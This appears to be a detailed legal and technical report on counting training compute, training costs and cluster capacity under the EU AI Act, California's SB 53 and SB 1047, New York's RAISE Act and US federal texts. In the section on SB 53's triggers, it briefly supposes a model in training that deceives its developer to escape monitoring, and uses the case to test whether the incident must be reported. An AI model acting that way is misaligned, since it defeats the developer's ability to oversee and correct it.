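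The limit applies to the total, so the estimate for a small item can be very uncertain. If pre-training took 8 × 10^24 FLOP, give or take 5%, and synthetic data took another 10^24, give or take 100%, the total of 9 × 10^24 could be wrong by at most 1.4 × 10^24, or about 16%, which is well within the limit.

Near the threshold of 10^25 FLOP, the margin allows the reported and true amounts to fall on opposite sides of it. A report of 8.0 × 10^24 FLOP is acceptable if the true amount is anywhere from 5.6 × 10^24 to 1.04 × 10^25, so the true amount could be above the threshold. The same is true of every report from about 7.7 × 10^24 up to the threshold. For reports from the threshold up to about 1.43 × 10^25, the true amount could be below the threshold.

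| Reported estimate (FLOP) | Lowest true amount within 30% | Highest true amount within 30% | Could the true amount be above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 × 10^24 | 5.3 × 10^24 | 9.8 × 10^24 | No |
| 8.0 × 10^24 | 5.6 × 10^24 | 1.04 × 10^25 | Yes |
| 9.8 × 10^24 | 6.9 × 10^24 | 1.27 × 10^25 | Yes |
| 1.2 × 10^25 | 8.4 × 10^24 | 1.56 × 10^25 | Yes, but it could also be below |
| 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.05 × 10^25 | 1.95 × 10^25 | Yes, throughout the range |

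The guidelines do not specify whether a provider should act on its central estimate or on the top of the range. The AI Act presumes high-impact capabilities when the computation used "is greater than" 10^25, and the Commission cannot change that by tolerating errors in a report. If the provider reporting 8.0 × 10^24 later calculates 1.04 × 10^25 from better records, its model is above the threshold, even if the first estimate was careful. The provider could argue that an honest estimate below the threshold is enough, because the Commission accepts estimates of this accuracy and bases its enforcement on the guidelines. The margin may protect the provider from blame for the error, but it does not raise the threshold to 1.3 × 10^25.

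The 30% is also an upper limit on the error, and a particular provider's uncertainty may be smaller. A provider that knows its total to within 5% has no reason to worry at 8.0 × 10^24, because the true amount is at most 8.4 × 10^24. A provider that can only just meet the 30% limit would do better to improve its records than to argue about the margin.

#### Honest estimates and convenient ones

The words "best judgement" make the Commission's test partly subjective. WilmerHale's summary omits them and requires only that the estimate be accurate to within the margin. A provider whose careful estimate later proves 40% too low would therefore fail the test as WilmerHale summarizes it, even though it has complied with the Commission's version.

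It is harder to say how far a provider may choose the figure that suits it. Suppose the formula gives 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP and the chip records, after the provider subtracts recomputation, give 1.1 × 10^25. The higher figure is 29% above the lower one, so the provider could report the lower one and claim to be within the margin even if the higher one is correct. A provider could also omit an item on purpose. The smaller provider in the earlier ledger, with a likely total of 1.05 × 10^25, could leave out its reinforcement-learning samples and report 9.3 × 10^24. The likely total is only 13% above that figure.

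Both reports would fall within the margin, but neither is easy to defend as a best judgement. The Commission introduced the margin to allow for difficulties in estimation, whereas leaving out a known item is a decision about what to count. A provider that reports the lower of two estimates needs a reason to think it is more accurate, such as a known fault in the chip records.

The 30% margin is a percentage of the reported figure, so a high report satisfies it slightly more easily than a low one. If two estimates differ by the average factor of 1.4, the lower is within 30% of the higher, but not vice versa. A report between the two can keep both within the margin until they differ by a factor of about 1.86. At the factor of two that Erben and colleagues cite, no single figure can do this, and the provider has to find out which estimate is wrong.

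Sometimes a provider cannot honestly claim 30% accuracy because it does not know how much generated text its supplier threw away. Suppose a provider uses 7 × 10^24 FLOP to train a model, partly on a trillion tokens of private text that a supplier generated with a 200-billion-parameter model. If the supplier kept everything its model wrote, generating the text took 4 × 10^23 FLOP, and the provider's total is 7.4 × 10^24. If the supplier kept one sample in ten, generation took 4 × 10^24 FLOP and the total is 1.1 × 10^25. If it kept one in a hundred, generation took 4 × 10^25 FLOP and the total is 4.7 × 10^25. The European Commission foresaw this difficulty in April and allowed "reasonable estimates" if the provider documented its method. The final text has no separate allowance for bought data, so a provider should ask for the supplier's rejection rate before signing the contract.

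#### What to write down

Whatever method it uses, the provider is expected to document its method, assumptions and uncertainties, but the guidelines contain no template for doing so. Erben and colleagues suggest keeping the cluster specifications for each phase of training, the utilisation achieved, the length of training, and the model's design, including the number of active parameters. For the 8,192-chip run above, a useful record would also include which kind of utilisation the 40% is, the amount of recomputation, and whether the token count comes from a plan or from the finished run.

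The record is useful even when the total is well below 10^25. Under the Act, the technical documentation for a general-purpose model must state the computational resources used to train it, and the AI Office can ask to see the documentation. If the office later questions the figure, the provider can use the record to show how it originally calculated it.

Erben and colleagues also suggest that officials compare a provider's hardware and formula estimates, and treat a more than tenfold gap as evidence of non-compliance. That would catch only gross misreporting. A provider that used 5 × 10^25 FLOP and reported 9 × 10^24 would be understating its compute by a factor of less than six. A factor of two would be a better threshold for starting to ask questions, though exceeding it would not prove dishonesty.

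### Estimating without a stated margin

Developers in the United States have much less guidance. California's SB 53 sets neither a method nor a margin of error, and neither did Biden's order. The Commerce reporting proposal and the diffusion rule specified parts of the method, but no developer has to follow either today. South Korea's draft guidelines list three methods, but law firms' summaries of the guidelines mention no margin of error.

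SB 53 applies to a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, whatever its developer believed, and doesn't require a reasonable estimate of compute. A California developer therefore cannot rely on the EU's margin of error. If it estimates 9 × 10^25 operations and the true figure is 17% higher, at 1.05 × 10^26, it has still trained a frontier model. In practice, officials will have only estimates, so a dispute would probably depend on whether the developer's estimate was reasonable.

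The best evidence of that would be agreement among independent sources. The Frontier Model Forum, the European Commission, and Erben and colleagues all count operations equally whatever their precision, and accept both the formula and the hardware method. The Forum and the Commission also exclude recomputation. An official might discount the Forum's recommendations because it represents the companies the law regulates, but the Commission does not represent them. A developer that follows these common practices, uses the same method for all its models and keeps its records would be in a strong position.

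Even if developers agree on these points, much of the count remains unsettled. Erben and colleagues discuss researcher Sara Hooker's criticism that compute policies do not specify how to handle quantisation and newer model designs. The criticism applies to SB 53. A developer with a mixture-of-experts model can cite expert practice, but nothing in the statute, for counting only the active parameters. If the result is close to 10^26, the developer should calculate the total with each defensible method. If any total exceeds the threshold, the cautious course is to treat the model as covered.

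## Counting before, during and after training

A developer can estimate the compute of a training run beforehand from the planned model size, the planned number of tokens and the chips it has reserved, or calculate it afterwards from records of what the chips did. The two figures often differ, since the developer may stop the run early, extend it because the model is still improving, or discard a week of training after a fault.

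The EU asks providers to forecast a model's training compute and then expects them to keep counting, because neither is enough alone. If a law relied only on counts of compute already used, officials would learn about a model only after its weights existed. *Recital 112*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, explains that early notice lets the AI Office prepare for a model's release and lets the provider start talking to the office. Early notice matters most for open-source models, because safeguards are harder to impose after release. Relying only on forecasts would miss every run that grew beyond its forecast and give developers a reason to forecast low.

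### The EU duty in order

The provider first estimates its cumulative compute before the large pre-training run begins. The European Commission asks for the total the provider will use, so a provider that plans to follow pre-training with reinforcement learning should count the compute for both.

If the estimate is above 10^25 FLOP, the provider must notify the Commission. The current text of the Act, on the European Commission's *Article 52* page, requires notice "without delay and in any event within two weeks" after the model meets the threshold or "it becomes known that it will be met".

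The guidelines set a lower standard than knowledge. A provider may have to notify once it can reasonably foresee that the model is "reasonably likely" to meet the threshold. For example, a provider that sees a 70% chance that it will extend a run past 10^25 does not know that it will pass the threshold, but it is reasonably likely to. A court could prefer the Act's wording, but a provider that waited for certainty would be relying on an argument the Commission has already rejected.

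The notification gives the estimate in FLOP to two significant figures and describes the method, including any approximations. Rounding can hide whether an estimate exceeds the threshold, since 1.04 × 10^25 and 9.96 × 10^24 both round to 1.0 × 10^25, but only the larger figure is above the threshold. A provider should therefore compare the unrounded figure with the threshold and ideally include that figure in the description of the method. Providers send notifications through EU SEND, the European Commission's platform for confidential documents.

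If the estimate is below the threshold, the provider does not have to send anything. Through the rest of training and after release, it should still monitor the compute it has used and the compute it expects to use.

### A run that grows past the threshold

Suppose a provider forecasts that a training run will use 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP, then extends the run and later adds unplanned reinforcement learning. The compute figures below are in units of 10^25 FLOP.

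| Date in 2027 | Event | Used so far | Expected total | EU duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 January | Provider finishes its first estimate | 0 | 0.90 | Record the method and assumptions |
| 11 January | Pre-training begins | 0 | 0.90 | Monitor used and expected compute |
| 1 March | Provider extends pre-training by 0.06 | 0.43 | 0.96 | Update the estimate |
| 12 April | Provider approves 0.12 of reinforcement learning | 0.80 | 1.08 | Notify without delay |
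| 26 April | Two weeks have passed | 0.92 | 1.08 | Last day to notify |
| 17 May | Reinforcement learning, begun on 3 May, takes the total past the threshold | 1.00 | 1.08 | Systemic-risk duties begin |
| 14 June | Training ends | 1.08 | 1.08 | Put the final figure in the technical documentation |

The two-week period starts with the decision of 12 April, five weeks before the model passes the threshold on 17 May. A provider that waited until 17 May and then took two weeks would notify on 31 May, five weeks late. The notification would report 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

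The dates also depend on what the provider intended in January. If it already planned the reinforcement learning then, its first forecast should have been 1.02 × 10^25, and the last day to notify was 18 January. An official who doubts that the provider decided on the addition later could check when it reserved the chips and began preparing practice problems for the model. The March extension brings the expected total to within 4% of the threshold. That gap is much smaller than the 30% error the Commission tolerates in an estimate, so the provider should check its figures carefully at that point.

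The last day to notify could be 27 April instead of 26 April, because the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) starts time limits on the working day after the event. The regulation applies this rule to time limits under the whole AI Act, but its opening article limits its scope to model evaluations and proceedings that may lead to fines, so it is unclear whether the rule covers notifications. The regulation also treats a document as received on the day the Commission sends an acknowledgement, so a provider that sends its notification on the last afternoon risks being late.

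### Contesting the classification

A provider can argue in its notification that its model should, as an exception, not count as a model with systemic risk. It can try to show that the model lacks high-impact capabilities, which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It can also argue that the model has such capabilities but presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The provider has to supply the evidence in either case.

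The European Commission does not accept safeguards as grounds for an exception. If a provider argues that its model is safe because it refuses dangerous requests, the Commission treats the refusals as a way of reducing a risk that still exists.

A provider has a better chance of rebutting the presumption with an argument about capabilities, particularly if its model is just above 10^25 FLOP. The Commission does not tie "most advanced" to a fixed level of ability, and it considers how far the model exceeds the compute threshold. As the leading developers use more compute, a model trained with 1.08 × 10^25 FLOP falls further behind theirs. The provider should send benchmark results, and the Commission strongly advises including details such as the model's architecture, number of parameters and training data. The Commission assesses whether the arguments "manifestly" call the presumption into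 question, which is a demanding standard.

A provider that notifies early has to make this argument before its model is finished. The Commission accepts forecasts of benchmark scores, for example from scaling analyses, which predict a large model's performance from that of smaller ones. But if the finished model turns out much weaker than the provider expected, Article 52 offers no clear way to make the argument later. The provision on requesting reassessment covers models the Commission designated on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, and does not mention models classified through the compute threshold. The provider could still ask the AI Office to consider new evidence.

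If the Commission intends to reject the arguments, it sends the provider a draft decision and hears the provider's response. Article 52 sets no deadline for the decision, and contesting the classification does not suspend the provider's duties. If the provider in the example above sends its arguments on 20 April and the Commission accepts them on 1 July, the provider has the full duties from 17 May until then, about six weeks. After that, the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision change substantially.

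### What follows a failure to notify

If a provider fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can designate the model. The provider's duties then date from when the model met the threshold, not from the designation, so a provider that miscounts could discover that it should have been doing risk assessments for the past year. If the Commission instead designates a model below the threshold because of its capabilities, the duties begin when the Commission informs the provider.

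The Commission can also fine a provider, up to the same maximum as for other breaches by model providers. According to the European Commission's *Article 101* page, it can do so only if the infringement was intentional or negligent. A provider whose careful estimate later proved too low would therefore have a good defence against a fine, especially if it notified the Commission promptly after finding the error.

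Before fining a provider, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The Commission has five years to act, and for a continuing infringement the five years start when the infringement ends. Failing to notify the Commission of a model above the threshold is probably a continuing infringement, in which case the five years would not start until the provider notified.

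The Commission's power to fine began on 2 August 2026, and it has said it will use that power against providers that are "not fully compliant on that date". This suggests that a provider that should have notified the Commission in September 2025 but did so in June 2026 would not be fined, while one that had still not done so by 2 August would be.

### Intended and planned training in the US texts

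Under California's SB 53, a company that intends to use enough compute becomes a frontier developer only once it has at least "initiated" the training, according to the text on CounselStack. If a company has reserved chips for a run of 2 × 10^26 operations starting next month, it becomes a frontier developer on the first day of the run, not when it reserves the chips.

The statute does not explain how to establish intention. Training plans, chip contracts and budgets would be the obvious evidence. But a developer might decide to train to 9 × 10^25 operations and continue only if the results are good, which makes it hard to tell whether it intends to pass the threshold. Under the EU guidelines, the question would instead be whether passing it is reasonably likely.

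SB 53's definition of a frontier model covers one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, which does not fit a model still in training. Suppose a developer plans to use 2 × 10^26 operations and has completed 6 × 10^25 when the model deceives it to escape monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The incident is reportable if the model is a frontier model. Read literally, the law already covers the developer as a frontier developer but does not yet cover its model as a frontier model. However, the definition of a frontier developer includes one that has "initiated" the training of a frontier model. This wording favours reporting, because nobody could initiate such training if only finished models qualified.

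The Commerce reporting proposal applied to training runs that had not yet started, because each quarterly report would have covered the next six months. A company that decided in January to begin a run in September would have left it out of its January report and included it in its April report. Officials would have learned of most large runs before they began, but a company that changed its plans just after one report could have waited almost three months to disclose the change.

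A run like the one in the timeline, but ten times the size, shows how these triggers differ. In January the developer has started training but intends to use only 9 × 10^25 operations, so it is not a frontier developer under California law. It becomes one on 12 April, when it decides to exceed 10^26 operations. Under the Commerce proposal, it would have included the run in its next quarterly report if pre-training and reinforcement learning counted as a single run.

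### A run cancelled below the threshold

Suppose a developer forecasts that a training run will use 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP but cancels it after 6 × 10^24. For the US texts, suppose the forecast is 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP and the developer cancels the run after 6 × 10^25.

| Stage | EU AI Act | SB 53 | Commerce proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned but not started | Notify within two weeks of the forecast | Not yet a frontier developer | Report if planned for the next six months |
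| Under way | No systemic-risk duties until the total passes 10^25 | Frontier developer | Report |
| Cancelled | Model never classified as having systemic risk | Probably no longer a frontier developer | Confirm for seven quarters that there is nothing new |

In the EU, the cancellation does not clearly excuse a provider that failed to notify. The provider could argue that Article 52 begins "Where a general-purpose AI model meets the condition", and that its model never met it. But the same sentence sets a deadline that can pass before the model meets the condition, and a provider cannot know in advance that it will cancel. If the provider did notify, it should write to the AI Office to correct the record, because the guidelines contain no procedure for withdrawing a notification.

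At 6 × 10^24 FLOP, the unfinished model is still far above the 10^23 criterion, so the ordinary rules for general-purpose models will probably apply if the provider releases it as a language model. If the provider later resumes training from the saved weights, the 6 × 10^24 FLOP counts towards the new total, and another 4 × 10^24 would bring it to the 10^25 threshold.

Under the better reading of SB 53, the developer's status ends when it decides to cancel the run, unless another model qualifies. The developer initiated training and once intended to use enough compute, but the law uses the present tense, "intends", and after the cancellation the developer has not used 10^26 operations and no longer intends to. The Commerce proposal would have had the longest effect, because a company that reported the run and then abandoned it would have kept sending quarterly confirmations for almost two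 years.

### Practice since August 2026

The Commission should already have some notifications. It expected providers to notify it within two weeks of 2 August 2025 if, on that date, they were training or planning a model with systemic risk for later release. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the AI Office has received information from providers since 2025. The Commission does not say how many compute notifications it received or from whom.

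There appear to be no public notifications, decisions on contested classifications, disputes over compute counts or fines for failing to notify. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, subject to the protection of trade secrets, but no official list seems to have appeared by December 2026.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. One concerned the safety and security of advanced models, and the other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), the security questions covered protection against model theft, access for outside evaluators and monitoring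 after release. Neither account mentions training compute.

The Commission did not at first name the recipients of its security requests. A later headline from the Swiss news site cash.ch, *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, names OpenAI and Anthropic and links the requests to attacks by AI models. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said some providers received no request because the Commission was already in close dialogue with them. Questions about compute counts may have come up in those private discussions, so the lack of public disputes is only weak evidence that providers and the AI Office agree on how to count.

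## Computing the dollar cost of training

After estimating its operations, a developer may also have to calculate what they cost. SB 1047 and the first signed version of New York's RAISE Act both combined the 10^26 threshold with a cost test, and the proposed federal FRONTIER Act combines it with a test of spending on AI. As of December 2026, no developer has to apply any of these tests, though the federal one could still become law.

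### Why legislators added a cost test

As computing gets cheaper, a fixed operation threshold covers more companies, including smaller ones. If the price of 10^26 operations fell from $100 million to $10 million, a start-up could afford a training run that only the richest companies can pay for now. A cost test of $100 million would exempt that start-up. Inside Global Tech, a law firm's blog, describes SB 1047's cost test as "designed to exclude models developed by small companies".

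According to the blogger thezvi in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, an earlier version of the bill covered models trained with 10^26 operations and also models expected to be about as capable as a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024 would be. Legislators then replaced this capability test with the cost test, so the bill no longer covered developers that reached the same capability with fewer operations, or that exceeded 10^26 operations but spent too little to meet the cost test.

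Staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection presented the $100 million figure as a guarantee to start-ups. A state agency could change the operation thresholds from 2027, but only the legislature could change the dollar figure. The staff also recognized that the legislature might have to act again if runs of 10^26 operations became both dangerous and cheaper than $100 million. The agency could not have solved that problem by lowering the operation threshold. At 50 cents per 10^18 operations, $100 million buys 2 × 10^26 operations, so thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 would have covered the same new models.

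### How SB 1047 priced compute

The California Legislature told developers to calculate cost using the "average market prices of cloud compute at the start of training". Companies that use the same compute therefore get the same figure, however they obtain their chips. For example, if three companies each use 80 million chip-hours when the average price is $1.50, each run is counted as costing $120 million, even if their actual spending differs. The first company rents at the average price and pays $120 million. The second pays $90 million because it gets a discount from a cloud provider that has invested in it. The third owns its chips, so its cost depends on how it spreads the purchase price over the years. If a $100 million threshold applied to actual spending, the second company would be exempt and the third could dispute how its costs were calculated.

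The bill did not specify which market price to use. Cloud providers usually charge more for chips rented by the hour than for chips reserved for a year. If those prices were $2.00 and $1.30, a training run of 70 million chip-hours would cost either $140 million or $91 million. The bill gave no method for averaging them and no rule for pricing chips that no cloud provider rents out. It accepted the cost "as reasonably assessed by the developer", so an official challenging the cost would have had to show that the developer's average was unreasonable, not just that a better one existed.

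The cost was calculated from compute prices at the start of training because developers needed to know by then whether their model was covered. Before training a covered model, they had to write a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down. The earlier wording that thezvi quotes referred to "the time of training", which could mean any day in a run lasting months. Fixing the date settled the price, but developers still had to forecast the amount of compute. When prices are falling, using the first day's price covers slightly more models than using the last day's, because the first day's price is the highest of the run.

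From 2026, the dollar figures would have risen each year with California's consumer price index, so 3% inflation would have raised the $100 million threshold to $103 million. Rising consumer prices and falling compute prices would both have moved models outside the law's scope.

The June 2024 version also capped fines at 10% of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour, for a first violation and 30% for later ones. This gave developers a second reason to keep their cost figures low.

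### A run of 10^26 operations

The hardware formula gives the number of chip-hours to price. For 10^26 operations on H100s, with a theoretical peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s and 40% utilisation:

1. Each chip performs 989 × 10^12 × 0.4, or about 3.96 × 10^14 operations per second.
2. The run takes 10^26 ÷ (3.96 × 10^14), or about 2.53 × 10^11 chip-seconds.
3. Dividing by 3,600 gives about 70.2 million chip-hours.
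4. The run costs $100 million at a price of about $1.42 per chip-hour.

The table applies this calculation to a range of assumed prices. The last column gives the number of operations a new model had to exceed to meet both of SB 1047's tests.

| Price per chip-hour | Cost of 10^26 operations | Operations a new model had to exceed |
|---|---|---|
| $3.00 | $211 million | 10^26 |
| $2.00 | $140 million | 10^26 |
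| $1.50 | $105 million | 10^26 |
| $1.20 | $84 million | 1.2 × 10^26 |
| $1.00 | $70 million | 1.4 × 10^26 |
| $0.70 | $49 million | 2.0 × 10^26 |

A developer planning a run of just over 10^26 operations could therefore have avoided being covered by the bill by waiting for the price to fall from $1.50 to $1.20. A reader commenting on *RTFB the RAISE Act*, a blog post about the New York law, pointed out that the law has the same gap. A run of that size would be exempt if it cost $99 million, and cheaper hardware would make the gap easier to exploit.

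Efficient engineering has the same effect as a lower price. At 50% utilisation the run takes 56.2 million chip-hours, so at $1.60 each it costs $90 million instead of $112 million. Training in 8-bit arithmetic, which H100s perform about twice as fast, would roughly halve the cost but leave the operation count unchanged, because operations count the same at any precision. Two developers could train identical models with the same number of operations, and only the less efficient one would spend enough to have duties.

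SB 1047 tied the cost to a "quantity of computing power", so an official could have argued for pricing the operations at what a typical cloud customer pays for them, regardless of the developer's own utilisation. But cloud providers charge for time, so someone would have had to decide what utilisation is typical to work out a price per operation.

### The separate test for fine-tuning

On the same assumptions, fine-tuning a covered model with 3 × 10^25 operations takes 21.1 million chip-hours. The cost exceeds the final bill's $10 million threshold at any price above about 47 cents per chip-hour, a third of the corresponding $1.42 for new models.

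The California Legislature also put the $10 million figure into the definition of a covered model derivative. Under the final text, a copy fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations was a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, a copy fine-tuned for $1 million was neither a derivative nor a newly covered model. The Legislature probably did not intend this, since such cheap adaptations are far more common than expensive ones. An official could have argued that the copy was still a covered model because of its original training.

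The committee's staff had already warned that small amounts of fine-tuning can matter. They cited OpenAI's statement that its models' behaviour begins to change after 50 to 100 training examples. The staff estimated that these examples contain roughly 200,000 tokens. Fine-tuning a model with 400 billion parameters on that many tokens takes about 5 × 10^17 operations, which cost about 50 cents at a dollar per 10^18 operations. A $10 million cost test is therefore a poor guide to whether fine-tuning has made a model dangerous.

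### The RAISE Act as first signed

New York's pricing rule was more specific than California's. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) used average "published" prices for cloud compute in the United States, again at the start of training and as reasonably assessed by the developer. A developer could look up these prices without knowing what its competitors had negotiated. Negotiated prices are often lower, so this rule would tend to give a higher cost.

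The Act counted only the cost of "the final training run". This clearly excluded experiments and abandoned runs, but it was less clear which stages counted when a model was trained in several. A model that cost $80 million to pre-train and another $30 million to train with reinforcement learning would exceed the $100 million threshold only if both stages were part of the final run.

In the original Act, the $5 million compute-cost figure applied only to distilled models, but descriptions of the Act often include a different test from an earlier print of the bill. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the Act as covering developers whose compute costs exceeded $5 million for one frontier model and $100 million overall. The New York State Senate published both prints, but the 2026 amendment identifies the law it replaced as the later one, S. 6953-B.

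| | Earlier print | Version signed in December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute to be priced | All compute used in training the model | Final training run only |
| Ordinary frontier model | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million | The same |
| Model distilled from a frontier model | No minimum cost | More than $5 million |
| Large developer | A frontier model costing more than $5 million, and more than $100 million in total on frontier models | Any frontier model, and more than $100 million in total on frontier models |

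In the signed version, the test of total spending mattered mainly to companies that had only distilled models, because anyone who had trained an ordinary frontier model had already spent more than $100 million on it. Only large developers, whose total spending exceeded $100 million, needed a safety protocol. Burgher Gray's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026), a law firm's critique, overlooks this when it warns that a start-up with $30 million in capital would have needed a protocol after spending $5 million on distillation.

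A company could also become a large developer without paying for any training, by buying the full intellectual property rights to a frontier model from the original developer. The developer's duties then passed to the buyer.

### From cost to revenue

California's second attempt initially had no money test. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) records that the committee added a revenue threshold, then set at $100 million, "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups", which was also the aim of SB 1047's cost test.

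The staff did not explain why they chose revenue over training cost, but the bill at that stage set criteria for the attorney general to use when updating the definition of a large developer. Developers should be able to apply the definition easily and before training, and outsiders should be able to verify the result. The previous year's revenue meets these criteria better than training cost does. A company has already calculated its revenue, and listed companies publish theirs, whereas the cost of a training run depends on a forecast of compute, the utilisation and the choice of market prices.

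New York changed its test mainly to match California's. Governor Hochul and legislative leaders agreed on the $500 million revenue threshold when she signed the original Act, according to the National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026). The New York State Senate (2026) then repealed the whole article containing the cost test and wrote a new one.

As compute gets cheaper, a cost test covers fewer models, but the present state laws cover more developers because they treat any foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations as a frontier model, whatever it cost. Revenue determines only which of these developers have the heavier duties. A start-up that one day trains such a model for $30 million would have to publish a basic transparency report, but not a safety framework.

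Revenue measures sales rather than work on AI, so a revenue test misses laboratories that are funded by investors or give their models away. The test also lags behind a company's growth. A company with revenue of $300 million in 2026 and $4 billion in 2027 would not be a large developer until 1 January 2028, by which time it could have released several frontier models. The test can also be too broad. A private university with a large hospital might have more than $500 million in revenue, which is one reason an exemption for academic research matters. Cooley notes that New York has such an exemption and California does not.

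The July 2025 version of SB 53 required the attorney general to propose a remedy to the legislature if developers with fewer resources might create substantial catastrophic risk. It did not let the attorney general extend the law to those developers.

### Spending under the FRONTIER Act

Under the July draft of the FRONTIER Act, a developer's status depends on both its AI development spending and its revenue over 36 months. The thresholds are $1 billion in spending and $50 million in revenue for a large developer, and $10 billion and $5 billion for a very large one. A laboratory that had spent $20 billion but had almost no revenue would therefore not qualify as a large developer.

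The U.S. House of Representatives text defines the spending as amounts "paid or incurred" for AI development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security or evaluation, so it counts actual spending rather than market value. If an unaffiliated cloud provider gave a developer computing worth $800 million for free, the developer could argue that it had paid and incurred nothing. Under SB 1047, the developer would have had to price that computing at market rates.

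A company's accounting method does not affect the total. Suppose a company buys chips for $1.2 billion and records the cost in its accounts at $200 million a year for six years. The accounts show $600 million over 36 months, but the draft counts the full $1.2 billion when the company incurs it. The full amount also drops out of the total at once. If the company incurred the cost on 15 January 2027, the monthly check on 1 February 2030 would be the first to exclude it, even if the chips were still training models.

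Deciding how much of that purchase to count is harder. The same chips may train models and answer customers' questions, and the draft's list does not include serving customers. If development takes 60% of the chips' time, its share is $720 million, which is below the threshold. The draft gives no method for dividing the cost, so the company would need records of how it used its chips, much as it does to count operations.

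The definition includes all AI development, not only work on frontier models. A carmaker that had trained one frontier model would have to add the billions it had spent on self-driving software. The $1 billion figure is closer to the old state tests than it looks. Denain and Wu estimated that final runs take about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development spending on compute. At that ratio, a company whose final runs cost $100 million would spend about $1 billion on research and development compute, before adding salaries.

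Cheaper compute would weaken this test as well, since a developer could do the same training for less than $1 billion. The draft lets the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security raise the dollar thresholds but not lower them, so only Congress could correct for falling prices.

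## Measuring the capacity of a computing cluster

Operation totals and dollar costs describe a training run, but Biden's 2023 order also required reports on the machines themselves. Any company, individual or other organisation that acquired, developed or possessed a "potential large-scale computing cluster" had to report the cluster's existence, location and total computing power, according to the order's text in the Federal Register. This applied even if no one had trained a large model on the cluster, so a cloud provider that only rented out chips also had to report.

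Capacity is easier for an official to check than the compute used in a training run. The official multiplies the number of chips by the speed on the manufacturer's data sheet, and doesn't need to know the model's size, the amount of data or the utilisation. This can also be done before a run begins. The Commerce Department wanted to know which companies had the hardware to develop dual-use foundation models, as well as which were already developing them (Federal Register text of its proposal). But capacity shows only what the owner could do, because a cluster that answers customers' questions all year has the same theoretical peak as an identical one that trains models.

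Export rules used theoretical peak performance long before AI laws did. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) replaced one such measure, Composite Theoretical Performance, with another, Adjusted Peak Performance. The change carried out a 2005 agreement under the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which member countries coordinate their export controls.

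### The test in Executive Order 14110

The order's interim test for clusters had three conditions:

- The machines had to be together "in a single datacenter".
- Data-centre networking of more than 100 gigabits per second (Gbit/s) had to connect them "transitively". Two machines are transitively connected if a chain of links joins them, even if they have no direct link.
- Their theoretical maximum capacity had to be 10^20 integer or floating-point operations per second "for training AI".

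The order did not specify "at least" or "more than" 10^20, but nobody would read it as covering only clusters of exactly that capacity.

An H100 performs 989 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, so a cluster needs about 101,000 of them to reach 10^20 FLOP/s. The chip is about twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic, and about half as many would be enough. The order did not name a precision, so it did not settle how many chips it takes to reach the threshold.

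It also did not specify whether a multiply-accumulate counts as one operation or two, and it did not mention sparsity, a feature that lets some chips skip multiplications by zero. Manufacturers often advertise a second peak speed, about twice the ordinary one, for calculations in which half the weights are zero.

| How the owner counts an H100's speed | Operations per second per chip | Chips needed for 10^20 |
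|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, each multiply-accumulate as one operation | 4.95 × 10^14 | 202,000 |
| 16-bit, each multiply-accumulate as two | 9.89 × 10^14 | 101,000 |
| 8-bit, each multiply-accumulate as two | 1.98 × 10^15 | 50,600 |
| 8-bit, as above, with sparsity | 3.96 × 10^15 | 25,300 |

"Theoretical maximum" suggests the fastest speed, while "for training AI" suggests the speeds that developers can use in training. The best reading is probably the 8-bit speed without sparsity, because developers can do much of their training in 8-bit arithmetic but rarely train with half of the weights at zero. On that reading, the owner of a cluster of 60,000 H100s would have had to report it. An owner who used the 16-bit speed would have concluded that the same cluster was 40% below the threshold.

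### From capacity to a training run

A cluster with a capacity of 10^20 operations per second performs 4 × 10^19 per second at 40% utilisation. At that rate, it reaches the order's threshold for models, 10^26 operations, in about 29 days. If the owner has only 50,600 H100s and trains in 16-bit arithmetic, the same run takes about 58 days.

The test therefore identified clusters that could train a model of reportable size in a month or two, but it missed developers who were willing to train for longer. A developer with 90 days needs a peak of only 3.2 × 10^19 operations per second, which about 32,500 H100s provide in 16-bit arithmetic. That developer would have had to report the model but not the cluster. A cluster at the threshold could perform about 1.3 × 10^27 operations in a year, enough to train a dozen models using 10^26 operations each.

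### The Commerce version

The Bureau of Industry and Security changed the test in its September 2024 proposal, and invited comments on what it called "updated collection parameters".

| | Executive Order 14110 | Commerce reporting proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Location | A single data centre | No condition |
| Networking | Over 100 Gbit/s | Over 300 Gbit/s |
| Capacity | 10^20 operations per second | More than 10^20 operations per second |
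| Sparsity | Not mentioned | Excluded |
| Multiply-accumulate | Not mentioned | Two operations |
| Precision | Not specified | Not specified |
| What the owner must report | Acquiring, developing or possessing a cluster | Acquiring, developing or "coming into possession of" a cluster |

The proposal's provisions on sparsity and multiply-accumulates removed most of the uncertainty about speed. Under the order, the threshold could be anywhere from 25,300 to 202,000 H100s. Under the proposal, the range was 50,600 to 101,000, and the remaining factor of two came entirely from numerical precision.

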